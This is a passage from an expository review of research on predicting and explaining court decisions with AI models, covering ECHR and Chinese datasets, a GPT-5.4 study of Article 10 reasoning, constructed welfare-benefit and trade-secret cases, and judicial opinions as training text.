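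The Court's judgments often refer back to the facts with phrases such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4", and these references are an easily collected substitute for an expert's markings. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, collected them for 11,000 cases, and a legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 of those cases. Their model had to select a few paragraphs and base its prediction on those. However, it predicted which articles the applicant had complained about, not what the Court decided, which the researchers considered a much harder task that relies heavily on precedent. A paragraph about police officers beating a prisoner is enough to suggest a complaint of inhuman treatment, but deciding the case also requires a rule about what counts as inhuman and an answer to the government's defence.

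### Starting from the evidence

At the start of a case, a lawyer has documents and witnesses but no findings of fact. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, tried to reproduce this position with 657 Chinese civil cases. In one, a landlord and a restaurant tenant disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out. The tenant submitted a closure request and chat messages to show that it had left by May 31, but the landlord said it was still there on July 7. The judge accepted the landlord's date, so the tenant owed rent for June. A model that is given the judge's finding does not have to resolve this dispute.

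Liu and colleagues asked models whether the court would grant each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. Always giving the most common answer would have been right for 39% of claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested in 2024, scored 50.8% when given the evidence, 52.6% when it first had to predict the facts from that evidence, and 56.4% when given the facts that the court had found. Predicting the facts first slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in cases where both sides had submitted evidence.

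The difference between 50.8% and 56.4% roughly shows how much the court's statement of facts helps a model. Part of that gain is legitimate, because finding the facts is a step in judging that the court has already done. But the experiment may understate the leak, because the descriptions of the evidence also came from published judgments. A cleaner test would use the documents the parties filed, which Aletras and colleagues wanted in 2016 but could not get.

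### Data without acquittals

Some datasets leave out one of the possible results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Guilt* that the standard collections of Chinese criminal cases contain only guilty verdicts. Models trained on them learn to choose a charge without considering whether the defendant committed a crime. DISC-LawLLM, the best of the Chinese legal models they tested, got 61% of the guilty cases right but none of the cases that should have ended in acquittal. It convicted a man of illegal logging for having three cubic metres of timber cut down without a licence, although the offence starts at ten cubic metres. It also convicted a thief who was too young to be criminally responsible and a man who had acted in self-defence.

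To supply the missing acquittals, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite guilty cases so that the defendant was innocent, for example by reducing the amount of timber. Five legal annotators then checked samples. China, like Germany, divides the question of guilt into three parts: whether the conduct fits the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. Asking Qwen2, a small general-purpose model, these questions separately raised its accuracy from 30% to 51% without additional training. Training it on 1,120 cases, half of them acquittals, raised its accuracy to 87%.

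These figures need a different baseline from the usual one because half of the test cases are acquittals, so a model that always answered "not guilty" would score 50%. On a small set of cases from another source, the trained model reached only 56%. The constructed cases also treat being deaf, mute or blind as a ground for acquittal. Under Article 19 of China's Criminal Law, a deaf-mute or blind offender is still guilty but may receive a lighter punishment or none. A model trained on these cases would learn that mistake along with the correct rules.

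The European data include both successful and unsuccessful complaints, but models trained on them still predict the unsuccessful ones poorly. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2023) reports an F1 score of 77 for complaints that succeeded and only 24 for those that failed. The second score was more than double that of earlier models. A model with this weakness would give false hope to applicants who go on to lose, and would be of little use in explaining why the government won.

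### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Large language models can write reasons for their predictions, but Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, argues that this does not solve the problem. If a model works from facts that the court wrote after deciding, it is not predicting the decision, so its reasons do not explain a prediction. Researchers also often grade such reasons by counting the words they share with a real judgment, and leaving out the word "not" would hardly change that score.

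Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had people grade the reasons instead. They used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and recent Article 10 cases. The model received the facts and national law as the judgment stated them, together with the case numbers of the precedents that the Court had cited. It wrote an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predicted whether there was a violation. The Court normally decides such cases in four steps:

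1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. Did the interference have a basis in national law? If not, there is a violation.
3. Did it pursue one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as national security or preventing crime? If not, there is a violation.
4. Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? The state needs relevant and sufficient reasons, and the restriction has to be proportionate to its aim. If it fails this test, there is a violation.

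The first of three prompts only described the task, while the expert prompt also set out the four steps. For the guide prompt, GPT-5.4 read the Court's official guide to Article 10, extracted a procedure from it and applied that procedure. Three senior law students with training in the Court's case law rated how comprehensive each step was compared with the Court's own reasoning, from 1 to 5, or zero if the step was missing. Three model graders (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the same. The students rated answers for only 22 of the dataset's 30 cases, and the main results below cover those 22.

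| Prompt | Matched the Court | Students' average rating | Model graders' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 18 of 22 (82%) | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert steps | 17 of 22 (77%) | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Court's guide | 17 of 22 (77%) | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always "violation" | 17 of 22 (77%) | – | – |

The expert steps produced the best reasoning but did not improve accuracy, and only one prompt beat the majority baseline, by a single case. Across the 60 answers that the students rated, reasoning quality was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right (a correlation of 0.08). Ratings averaged 4.27 for answers with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones, so rewarding correct predictions would barely have favoured better reasoning.

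GPT-5.4 hardly needed to be taught the four steps. With the task-only prompt, the students found each step in its answers in about 96% of cases on average. The step it missed most often was whether the interference had a legal basis. As printed in the paper, the last step of the expert prompt is to predict a violation if the restriction *was* necessary, which reverses the correct rule. If GPT-5.4 received that wording, it still applied the correct rule in at least one case.

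### A prisoner's printouts

That case was *Tergek v. Türkiye*, decided in April 2025. The applicant was in prison for belonging to an organisation that Türkiye classes as terrorist. His sister sent him 31 pages printed from the internet, and his wife later sent 61 more. He said the pages contained exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld both sets. A Turkish judge ordered the release of the first set, which reached him about a year late, but he never received the second.

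GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts. Its stated reasons were that the prison had refused a whole category of documents without reading them, had identified no dangerous passage and had not considered removing only the pages it objected to. This is a respectable argument, and a lawyer for the prisoner could have used much of it.

The Court found no violation. It accepted that checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff. Books and periodicals normally go through some review before publication, while anyone can hide a message in a stack of printed pages. Prisoners could also get publications in other ways, including from the prison library. The Court therefore left the matter to the Turkish authorities.

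The model did not have some of this information. The Court treated the legal basis as settled because the parties did not dispute it, and six of the ten paragraphs it cited from earlier in the judgment summarised the government's arguments, which GPT-5.4 was not given. The Court's Article 10 ruling also concerned only the wife's printouts, while all three answers relied partly on what happened to the sister's.

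But the facts given to the model did include the central argument. Paragraph 23 describes an earlier ruling in which Türkiye's Constitutional Court said that inspecting photocopies as if they were publications would put an unreasonable burden on prisons. None of the three answers cites that paragraph or discusses the burden. They do criticise the Constitutional Court for rejecting the prisoner's complaint with only a brief reference to its earlier case law, which is the ruling described in paragraph 23.

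With the task-only prompt, GPT-5.4 also misused a precedent. The Court cited *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* for the point that a general rule can be more practical than examining each case separately, but GPT-5.4 cited it to show that prisons must examine each document. The model had received only the case number, not the text.

Raina and colleagues discuss this case because it shows several errors that recurred across the dataset. With the expert prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. A firm finding would have settled the case, but the model carried on to the next step. It also relied heavily on the Turkish judge who had ruled for the prisoner, although the European Court must make its own assessment. Its analysis of proportionality was often shallow and missed practical considerations such as the workload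 of prison staff. More generally, it leaned towards predicting a violation. It cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the Court's 13 or so, but did not invent any paragraph numbers.

### How much the ratings show

The students' ratings are less precise than the averages suggest. Their comprehensiveness ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most ratings were 4 or 5, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement score was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raina and colleagues reasonably attribute the low score to the narrow range of the ratings. All three students also ranked the prompts in the same order, so the finding that the expert steps helped is fairly secure.

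The correlation of 0.08 is less reliable. Noise in the ratings biases any correlation towards zero, and with 60 answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The uncertainty is even greater because the 60 answers cover only 22 cases. The study rules out a close link between good reasoning and correct predictions in this sample, but a modest link could easily exist.

The three model graders agreed with each other (0.41 on the same scale) far more than the students did, but their ratings of comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but cannot replace people. They may be right, but the students' averages are so noisy that, by a standard correction, even a perfect grader probably could not have reached much more than 0.5, so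 0.33 is better than it looks. Ratings from experienced human rights lawyers would show whether the graders or the students were more accurate.

The study also covers only one article of the Convention and one model, GPT-5.4, whose successor came out before the project ended. The model's training data run to the end of August 2025, so it may have seen roughly half of the judgments. OpenAI does not release the model's full reasoning, so nobody could check whether the written reasons reflected how it reached its answers.

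### What results are good for

Outcome data are still useful because they are plentiful and easy to check. Chalkidis and colleagues used a program to collect about 11,500 cases, while the students in the GPT-5.4 study rated answers for 22. Two lawyers may disagree about whether an analysis of proportionality deserves a 3 or a 4, but they can look up whether the Court found a violation.

Results are also the only way to check whether a model's confidence is justified. Even a good written justification cannot show this. Suppose a model gives each of 100 pending cases a 70% chance of a violation. If the Court finds violations in about 70 of them, the model is well calibrated, and an applicant can sensibly use its forecasts to decide whether to settle. The GPT-5.4 study collected only yes-or-no predictions, so it did not measure calibration.

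Large sets of results can also reveal influences that judges leave out of their reasons, such as the sympathy effect in the war crimes experiment. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that human rights organisations could use predictive models to look for bias in a court's decisions. A model used this way should pick up legally irrelevant patterns, provided they come from the judges and not from how the dataset was assembled.

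A model's calibration holds only for cases like those in its data, and published judgments are a small and unusual selection. In 2015 the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, according to Aletras and colleagues. Single judges dealt with most of the rejected applications and did not have to give reasons. A model calibrated on the judgments would greatly overestimate a new application's chance of success, and it would have little public text from which to learn why most applications fail.

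## Cases built so that the right reasons are known

Real judgments contain misleading cues, and nobody has a complete statement of the rules behind them, so it is hard to tell why a model matched the court. Researchers can get around this by inventing the cases. They write a rule, have a program generate thousands of cases and apply the rule to each, and train a model on the facts and results alone. Because they know the rule, they can then write new cases that a model will get right only if it has learned a particular part of that rule.

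### A benefit for hospital visits

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
2. have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
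6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or further away if the spouse is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases. Half of the claimants met every condition. For the other 1,200, the program made six groups of 200, made each group fail a different condition, and filled in the remaining details at random. Every case also included 52 irrelevant attributes. Three small neural networks trained on these cases correctly predicted who was entitled in 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new cases.

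Bench-Capon then took claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age. Age had some effect on the third, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. The distance condition had no effect on any of the three.

A 40-year-old woman might claim the benefit for visiting her brother, with £8,000 in savings and two contributions paid. She is too young, but a network that ignores age will still refuse her because she also fails other conditions. Another 40-year-old woman might claim for visiting her husband, an in-patient ten miles away, with £1,000 in savings and all five contributions paid. Her age is the only reason to refuse her, so the same network will pay her.

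Claimants like the second woman were rare in the data, because someone generated to fail the age condition usually failed another by chance. Bench-Capon calculated how this affects the score of a network that applies four conditions and ignores the other two. The network can err only on the 400 claimants generated to fail one of the ignored conditions, and only when they happen to meet the four it applies. If the chance of meeting each of those four is one half, the network makes 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 errors in 2,400 cases, a score of about 99%.

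When Bench-Capon tested the networks on data in which every refused claimant failed exactly one condition, they scored only 72% to 77%. After he retrained them on cases of that kind, one network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached 98% on the harder test. Those two also came closer to the correct rules. Their age threshold was still 15 years too low, but the gap between men and women was now the correct five years, and the distance rule switched at 40 miles, where before it had never switched. Their scores on the original test hardly changed (99.25% and 99.00%, against 99.25% and 98.90% before), so a developer who had only that test would have had no reason to prefer the retrained networks.

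Bench-Capon thought real claims might look more like the second training set than the first, since people with no hope of qualifying seldom apply. But that assumes claimants know the conditions, and he warned against relying on that assumption.

### Testing one condition at a time

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added two test sets. In one, only age and sex could decide the case, and in the other only distance and the type of patient could. Networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored about 99% on the ordinary test and 50% on the distance test, no better than guessing. More data helped only a little. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest network after training on 50,000 cases.

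| Refused claimants in the training data | Ordinary test | One failure per refusal | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and patient type decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at least one condition | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Fail exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that refused everybody would score 57.5% on the age test, so 60.2% shows that the network barely learned the condition. The 99.8% in the first row doesn't show otherwise. Going by the ranges of values that Steging and colleagues used, a network could score about the same by applying the other four conditions perfectly and ignoring these two.

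Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule. Under Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, people must compensate for the damage they cause by an unlawful act if the act is imputable to them, for instance because they were at fault. The researchers reduced this to ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. After training on 500 cases, their largest network was right about 98% of the time. But in cases where everything except imputability pointed to liability, they report that it wrongly held people liable 87.5% of the time. The network's 91% accuracy on the same test implies a lower error rate for these cases, about two-thirds.

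In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), the same three researchers studied the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention. Legal experts had already broken the article down into a tree of five issues and 32 yes-or-no facts, similar to the issue trees that can be drawn from judgments. There is a violation only if all five issues are decided in the applicant's favour. The researchers generated 5,000 cases, trained a network on them, and tested it on each issue separately, using a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. They then retrained it on 5,000 cases in which every failed complaint failed on exactly one issue.

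| Training data | Ordinary test | Issue 3 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| Redesigned | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.1 |

The other three issues are simpler, and the network had already learned them almost perfectly. The redesigned data helped most when there were few training cases, and still helped when the researchers deleted facts at random or reversed up to about 30% of them.

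Steging and colleagues acknowledge that building the redesigned set requires full knowledge of the rule, and that a program that simply applied the experts' tree would beat the network. Their work is still useful for choosing examples, because a model learns much more about a point from a claim that fails on that point alone than from a claim that fails on four. Someone collecting real cases can look for these near misses without knowing the whole rule.

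The same group has since generated puzzles for language models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), one witness says the train is late, a second says the first is lying, a third may say the second is lying, and so on. A program works out the correct answer and can produce new puzzles of any length, so a model cannot have memorised them. Models from late 2024 often failed even short puzzles. Those models are now well out of date, but the researchers can make the puzzles longer as models improve.

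### Arguing with factors

A claimant either meets the conditions of the welfare benefit or fails them. In much of case law, some facts help one side and some help the other, and the court has to weigh them. Researchers represent such facts as factors, which are typical patterns of fact that each favour one side. The best-known examples come from two programs about US trade secret law, in which a business sues somebody for taking its confidential information. Kevin Ashley's HYPO compared cases along dimensions that favour one party or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO turned these into 26 factors, which Zhang and Ashley (2026) list in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*

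Four of those factors are enough for an argument. Suppose the plaintiff won an earlier case and now another plaintiff relies on it.

| Factor | Favours | Earlier case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
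| Others could learn the information by taking the product apart | Defendant | No | Yes |

The plaintiff cites the earlier case and points to the first two factors, which both cases share. The defendant distinguishes that case using the other two. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turns these moves into formal rules based on CATO. A difference counts as a distinction only if it weakens the new case for the side that won the earlier one, and both differences here do.

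The plaintiff can downplay the distinction over security measures, which mattered because they showed that the business tried to keep its secret. The nondisclosure agreement shows that too. The fourth factor is harder to answer, and the defendant can emphasise it, because nothing in the earlier case suggested that outsiders could work the information out for themselves. Under these rules, a distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

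The defendant can also cite a different case that the defendant won. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a stricter exchange, in which each side may cite a past case only if the new case shares every factor in the past case. The plaintiff's precedent would not qualify, because the new case lacks the security measures. If the side defending the default result can no longer answer, it loses.

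*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) studies an influential model in which a party who won an earlier case must also win any new case that is at least as strong for that party. If the new plaintiff had taken security measures and nobody could have learned the secret from the product, the plaintiff would have to win under the precedent. But the new case is weaker on both points, so the judge can rule for either side and has to explain why.

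Since a program can apply such rules, it can also mark a model's answers. Zhang, Gray and colleagues generated 253 problems for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case, and gave them to models from mid-2025. All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 92% when the reasoning models had to say whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, and to between 11% and 34% when they had to find every significant distinction. In that last task, one missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. In one example, a model called a distinction significant because it had overlooked a factor in the precedent that served the same purpose, which an opposing lawyer could easily point out.

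These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved quickly, so newer ones may well do much better. The marking program is the more lasting result, because it could produce any number of training problems and reward each step of the argument regardless of who won.

For now, models mostly have to find the factors in ordinary prose. To test whether models represent factors internally, Zhang and Ashley had a model write about 7,000 short passages that each expressed a known factor, plus about 900 that expressed none. They fed these passages to three small open models and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations. The classifier could tell almost perfectly whether each of the 26 factors was present.

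However, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well, so the experiment cannot show whether the models had learned the legal concept or just its vocabulary. In the smallest model, the strongest single signal for "others could take the product apart" was also the strongest for "the defendant did take it apart". These are different defences, and a defendant who had only the first would still have to explain where the information came from.

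### Pairs that differ in one fact

Zhang and Ashley suggest writing passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. Chen, Cai and colleagues built 8,000 short criminal cases in Chinese along these lines for *Which Changes Matter?* (2026). Some changes should alter which statutes apply, such as reducing a theft to below the threshold amount, making an intentional act negligent, or having the defendant act in self-defence. Others should make no difference, such as changing the defendant's gender, paraphrasing the facts, or adding a misleading reference to a statute that does not apply.

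GPT-5.2 was tested alone and as part of a system called LexGuard. In LexGuard, a language model first translates the statutes into formal conditions. One copy of the model then reads the case as a prosecutor and another as defence counsel, and each extracts facts and proposes statutes. Finally, a logic program checks which proposed statutes the facts satisfy.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
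|---|---|---|
| Answer changed when it should | 74% | 84% |
| Score for choosing the right statutes after such a change | 69% | 77% |
| Answer stayed the same under misleading additions | 6% | 26% |

Chen and colleagues define the first row as the share of pairs in which the answer changed at all, so a model that changed its answers at random would do well. The last row shows that this is a real concern, since GPT-5.2 hardly ever gave the same set of statutes after a distraction was added. A better score would give credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right. Training also needs both changes that matter and changes that don't, because a model that saw only the first kind could learn to react to every change.

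Constructed cases have also exposed a problem with how current models use past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, by showing them the facts of past cases, without the outcomes, before asking them to approve or deny a new request. All six were *less* likely to approve after seeing past cases whose facts supported approval than after seeing past cases whose facts supported denial. One possible explanation is that a strong past case makes the new one look weak by contrast, as if a judge refused a deserving claimant because an earlier claimant had deserved it more.

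### Rules without sharp edges

All of this assumes that somebody can write the rule down. General words such as "reasonable" or "vehicle" leave some cases unclear, which legal philosophers call open texture. In *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Bench-Capon and Visser call the problem pervasive and think a system must deal with it to handle any but entirely straightforward cases. A benefit with six exact conditions seems a poor model of such law. Bench-Capon conceded that his problem looked open-textured only to someone who did not know the conditions, but he also reported broadly identical results when he blurred the sharp limits.

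The objection is weaker when constructed cases are used as a test. If a model overlooks an age limit of 60, we have no reason to trust it with a word like "reasonable". But passing the test proves little about how a model handles vague rules, and as training data, constructed cases leave out much of the work of judging. In the Dutch data, one of the ten yes-or-no facts is whether common opinion makes someone answerable for an act, a question a court might spend pages on. Factors have the same limitation. A company that puts its designs on an open shared drive has taken no security measures, but it is less clear whether a password that the whole office knows counts as one.

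In the deposit case, a builder can write one version in which the landlord's list arrives on day 29 and another in which it arrives on day 31, and label both with certainty. Nobody can label every possible stain on the carpet that way. But if a court has held that one stain went beyond ordinary wear, a larger stain on the same carpet does too, other things being equal. The builder can use this to label many pairs correctly without knowing where ordinary wear ends. To learn how people argue about where it ends, a model needs text in which judges have had to decide.

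## Judicial opinions as training text

Courts have published millions of opinions, by far the largest body of text in which people with the power to decide a dispute explain their decisions. In the United States, anyone may copy these opinions.

### Where the text comes from

These are the main open collections.

| Collection | Contents | Approximate size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project | Printed US decisions up to 2020 | 6.7 million cases | Any use |
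| CourtListener | US opinions, with new ones added continually, plus court filings and recordings | More than 8 million decisions | Opinions free to reuse |
| Pile of Law (2022) | Opinions, statutes, contracts and other legal text, mostly American | 256 gigabytes | Non-commercial use |
| MultiLegalPile (2023) | Legal text in 24 languages | 689 gigabytes | Vary by source |
| Common Pile (2025) | Openly licensed text of all kinds, including US opinions | 8 terabytes | Commercial use allowed |

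Harvard Law School's library built the Caselaw Access Project by scanning about 40 million pages of law reports, the printed volumes of court decisions. A company that helped pay for the scanning could limit bulk downloads until 2024. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has copied Harvard's cases, so the first two totals overlap heavily.

US judges' opinions are not protected by copyright, a rule that goes back to the Supreme Court's early decisions. Publishers can own the copyright in what their editors add, such as headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case. Headnotes would make attractive training data because each pairs a passage of an opinion with the rule it supports.

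Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copyright infringement in 2020. Ross was building a search engine for legal questions, and a contractor had supplied it with training questions that lawyers wrote using Westlaw's headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, partly because Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw. He said his ruling covered only AI that does not generate text.

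The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed to review, before any trial, whether headnotes are original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. It heard argument in December 2025. A developer should follow that court's answers rather than Bibas's ruling. Neither question affects the opinions, and a developer who wants summaries can pay lawyers to write new ones from the opinions.

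### A fox on a beach

*Pierson v. Post*, a New York decision from 1805, is only a few pages long but has all the parts of a modern opinion. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across waste land by the sea. Jesse Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, and Pierson appealed.

| Part | In this case | What a model could learn from it |
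|---|---|---|
| Facts | Post was chasing the fox, and Pierson knew this when he killed it | Which details a court needs to state |
| Issue | Does chasing a wild animal make it yours? | How to turn a quarrel into a question of law |
| Rule | You must capture the animal, trap it or mortally wound it | How to draw one rule from several older authorities |
| Application | Post had only chased the fox, so he did not own it | How to compare facts with the conditions of a rule |
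| Answer to the loser | The English cases mostly turned on statutes or on who owned the land, and Pierson's rudeness was not a legal wrong | How to distinguish precedents, and how to tell people with a real grievance that they have no claim |
| Dissent | A hunter with a reasonable prospect of catching the fox should own it | The best argument for the opposite result |

The judges also gave reasons for preferring one rule to another. Daniel Tompkins, who wrote for the majority, thought that a clear rule would keep the peace, because people would quarrel if chasing an animal were enough to own it. Brockholst Livingston, who dissented, regarded foxes as pests and asked who would get up at dawn to hunt them if a "saucy intruder" could take the prize at the end of the day.

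A table of outcomes would record only that Pierson won. A reader can also learn from the two opinions how the case would have come out on different facts. Post would have won under either judge's rule if he had mortally wounded the fox and kept up the chase, and he would have lost under either if his hounds had lost the trail an hour earlier. The judges disagree only about the cases in between, where they argue from the purposes of the law, a kind of reasoning that constructed cases cannot teach.

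### What opinions leave out

Judges on a multi-member court usually vote in private, and one of the majority writes the opinion. The others may ask for changes before they sign, so a vague sentence can be a compromise between judges who disagree. Because the drafts and conversations stay private, the published text contains many arguments that survived this process and hardly any that a judge tried and gave up. A model trained on it therefore gets few examples of abandoning a bad argument, which is a large part of reasoning well.

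In the United States, law clerks, typically recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, often draft opinions. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* examines why some states let these courts, which hear most state appeals, decide cases with little or no explanation. One justification is that clerks write most of the opinions anyway, so little is lost by shortening them. Another is that these courts only correct errors rather than develop the law.

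Clerks' role in drafting opinions matters less for training data in general than for modeling a particular judge. Once a judge signs an opinion, it is the court's explanation, whoever drafted it, and the parties can rely on it or appeal against it. But a model trained to imitate one judge may end up imitating a succession of clerks.

An opinion also contains only the facts that its author thought necessary. The report of *Pierson v. Post* does not mention how far the hounds were from the fox. The distance is irrelevant under the majority's rule but could decide the case under the rule in Livingston's dissent. Anyone using the case to teach a model Livingston's approach would have to invent the distance.

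Posner and Saran point out that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. If the landlord's list of deductions arrived on day 200, a sensible landlord would return the deposit, and no appeals court would write about it. Published opinions therefore overrepresent close cases, and a model trained on them could overestimate how often the law is unclear.

### What a judge owes the loser

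Opinions can still be the right target even though they hide much about how judges decide, including the influence of sympathy. A judge owes the losing party a public justification, but doesn't owe anyone an account of the decision's psychological causes. A tenant can appeal because the judge misread the statute, but can do nothing about the judge having been in a bad mood. Later courts also follow the published reasons. If the hidden causes of decisions are things like mood and sympathy, a developer has little reason to want a model to learn them.

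Having to write reasons can also affect the decision. American judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot defend their vote on paper. The judge may then change sides. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the public sees only the final version.

This reply succeeds for the text a model should produce, but it leaves open how the model should choose a result. *Pierson v. Post* contains a respectable argument for each side, and a model that had learned to write both could defend either result on request. A developer who trains a model on opinions therefore still has to test the model's decisions separately.

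### Dissents, concurrences and reversals

A concurrence is an opinion by a judge who accepts the result but gives different or additional reasons. Suppose three judges hear the deposit case and all vote for the tenant. Outcome data would record three identical votes, but two of the judges write that the landlord's list was late, and the third writes that the damage was ordinary wear. If the next landlord sends the list on time, only the third judge's reasoning still favours the tenant.

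Dissents are useful because they reason from the same facts as the majority opinion to a different result. They also contain arguments for the losing side written by a judge, who has no client to please. When a higher court reverses a decision, its opinion explains what the lower court got wrong, so the two opinions together give a model a flawed argument and its correction.

All of this depends on labels. Developers have to link each reversed decision to the one that reversed it, because a reversed opinion often stays in a database with its text unchanged. They also have to mark dissents, because a model that mistook Livingston's dissent for the law would conclude that Post owned the fox. Even with these labels, a reversal is evidence of bad reasoning but not proof, because the higher court may have erred.

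*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses dissents to study why judges with the same materials disagree. Its dataset contains 489 US Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. For 110 of these cases, three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy in each opinion, such as whether it leaned towards natural law (the view that law depends partly on morality) or legal positivism (the view that law depends on what institutions have laid down). Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the leading models agreed with the annotators almost as often.

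In a second test, ten models predicted how a particular justice would answer the main legal question in a case. They received a summary of the facts, the question and a profile of the justice, but not the justice's name. The profile consisted of 14 numbers summarising the philosophy in the justice's earlier opinions. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Information about the justice | Majority opinions | Dissents | Overall |
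|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The score in the first row is necessarily 50%, because a model without a profile has the same information for both opinions in a case and its answer fits only one of them. The profiles helped a good deal with dissents, but the models still gave the majority's answer for most of the dissenting justices. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71.2% overall.

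Zheng and colleagues argue that correct predictions reflect reasoning about philosophy because the justice's name was hidden. But the model may also be able to tell from the 14 numbers whether a justice is liberal or conservative, and could combine this with what it remembers about how the justices voted. Comparing predictions based on the profiles with predictions based on a one-word political label would show how much the philosophical detail adds.

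A model trained on all judges' opinions learns from people with conflicting judicial philosophies. *JudgeMeNot*, a 2026 project, instead concerns models of individual judges who write in Hebrew. A model of one judge could approach the law more consistently, but it could also reproduce that judge's mistakes. A judge's phrasing is easier to copy than the judge's reasoning, so a convincing imitation is weak evidence that the model would handle a new legal problem as the judge would.

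### CourtReasoner

In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write the reasoning section of an opinion. They started with 50 US cases, mostly appeals, from the Caselaw Access Project. Their annotators, lawyers and paralegals hired through the freelancing site Upwork, worked about 300 hours in total.

For each case, an annotator took the opening paragraph of one part of the court's analysis. GPT-4o turned it into a legal question, which the annotator checked. The model under test received the question, the court's introduction and statement of facts, and the side it had to support. It could search for precedents but had instructions not to cite the case itself or anything decided later. It then had to write the whole analysis.

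CourtReasoner measures almost only how well a model justifies a decision. The model was given the outcome and had to write the reasoning for it, like a clerk drafting an opinion after the judge has voted.

Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 in three ways:

- **Citation relevance:** are the cited cases relevant to the question?
- **Constraint extraction:** does the answer correctly state the conditions that had to hold for each cited case to come out as it did?
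- **Argument validity:** does the answer show, without distorting the facts, that those conditions hold here?

If the cited case were *Pierson v. Post*, the second score would depend on stating that a hunter must capture, trap or mortally wound the animal. The third would depend on showing that the hunter in the new case had done one of these.

Han and colleagues tested five systems from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o3 with search, an open-source research agent, their own retrieval system drawing on 6.7 million cases, and the "deep research" versions of Gemini and GPT-4o, which search the web at length before answering. They asked only GPT-4o to argue for the side that lost in court. In other versions of the task, they deleted one fact and asked the model to reach the court's result without it. GPT-4o's average scores were as follows.

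| Task | Citations | Constraints | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the court's side | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Same side, most important fact deleted | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
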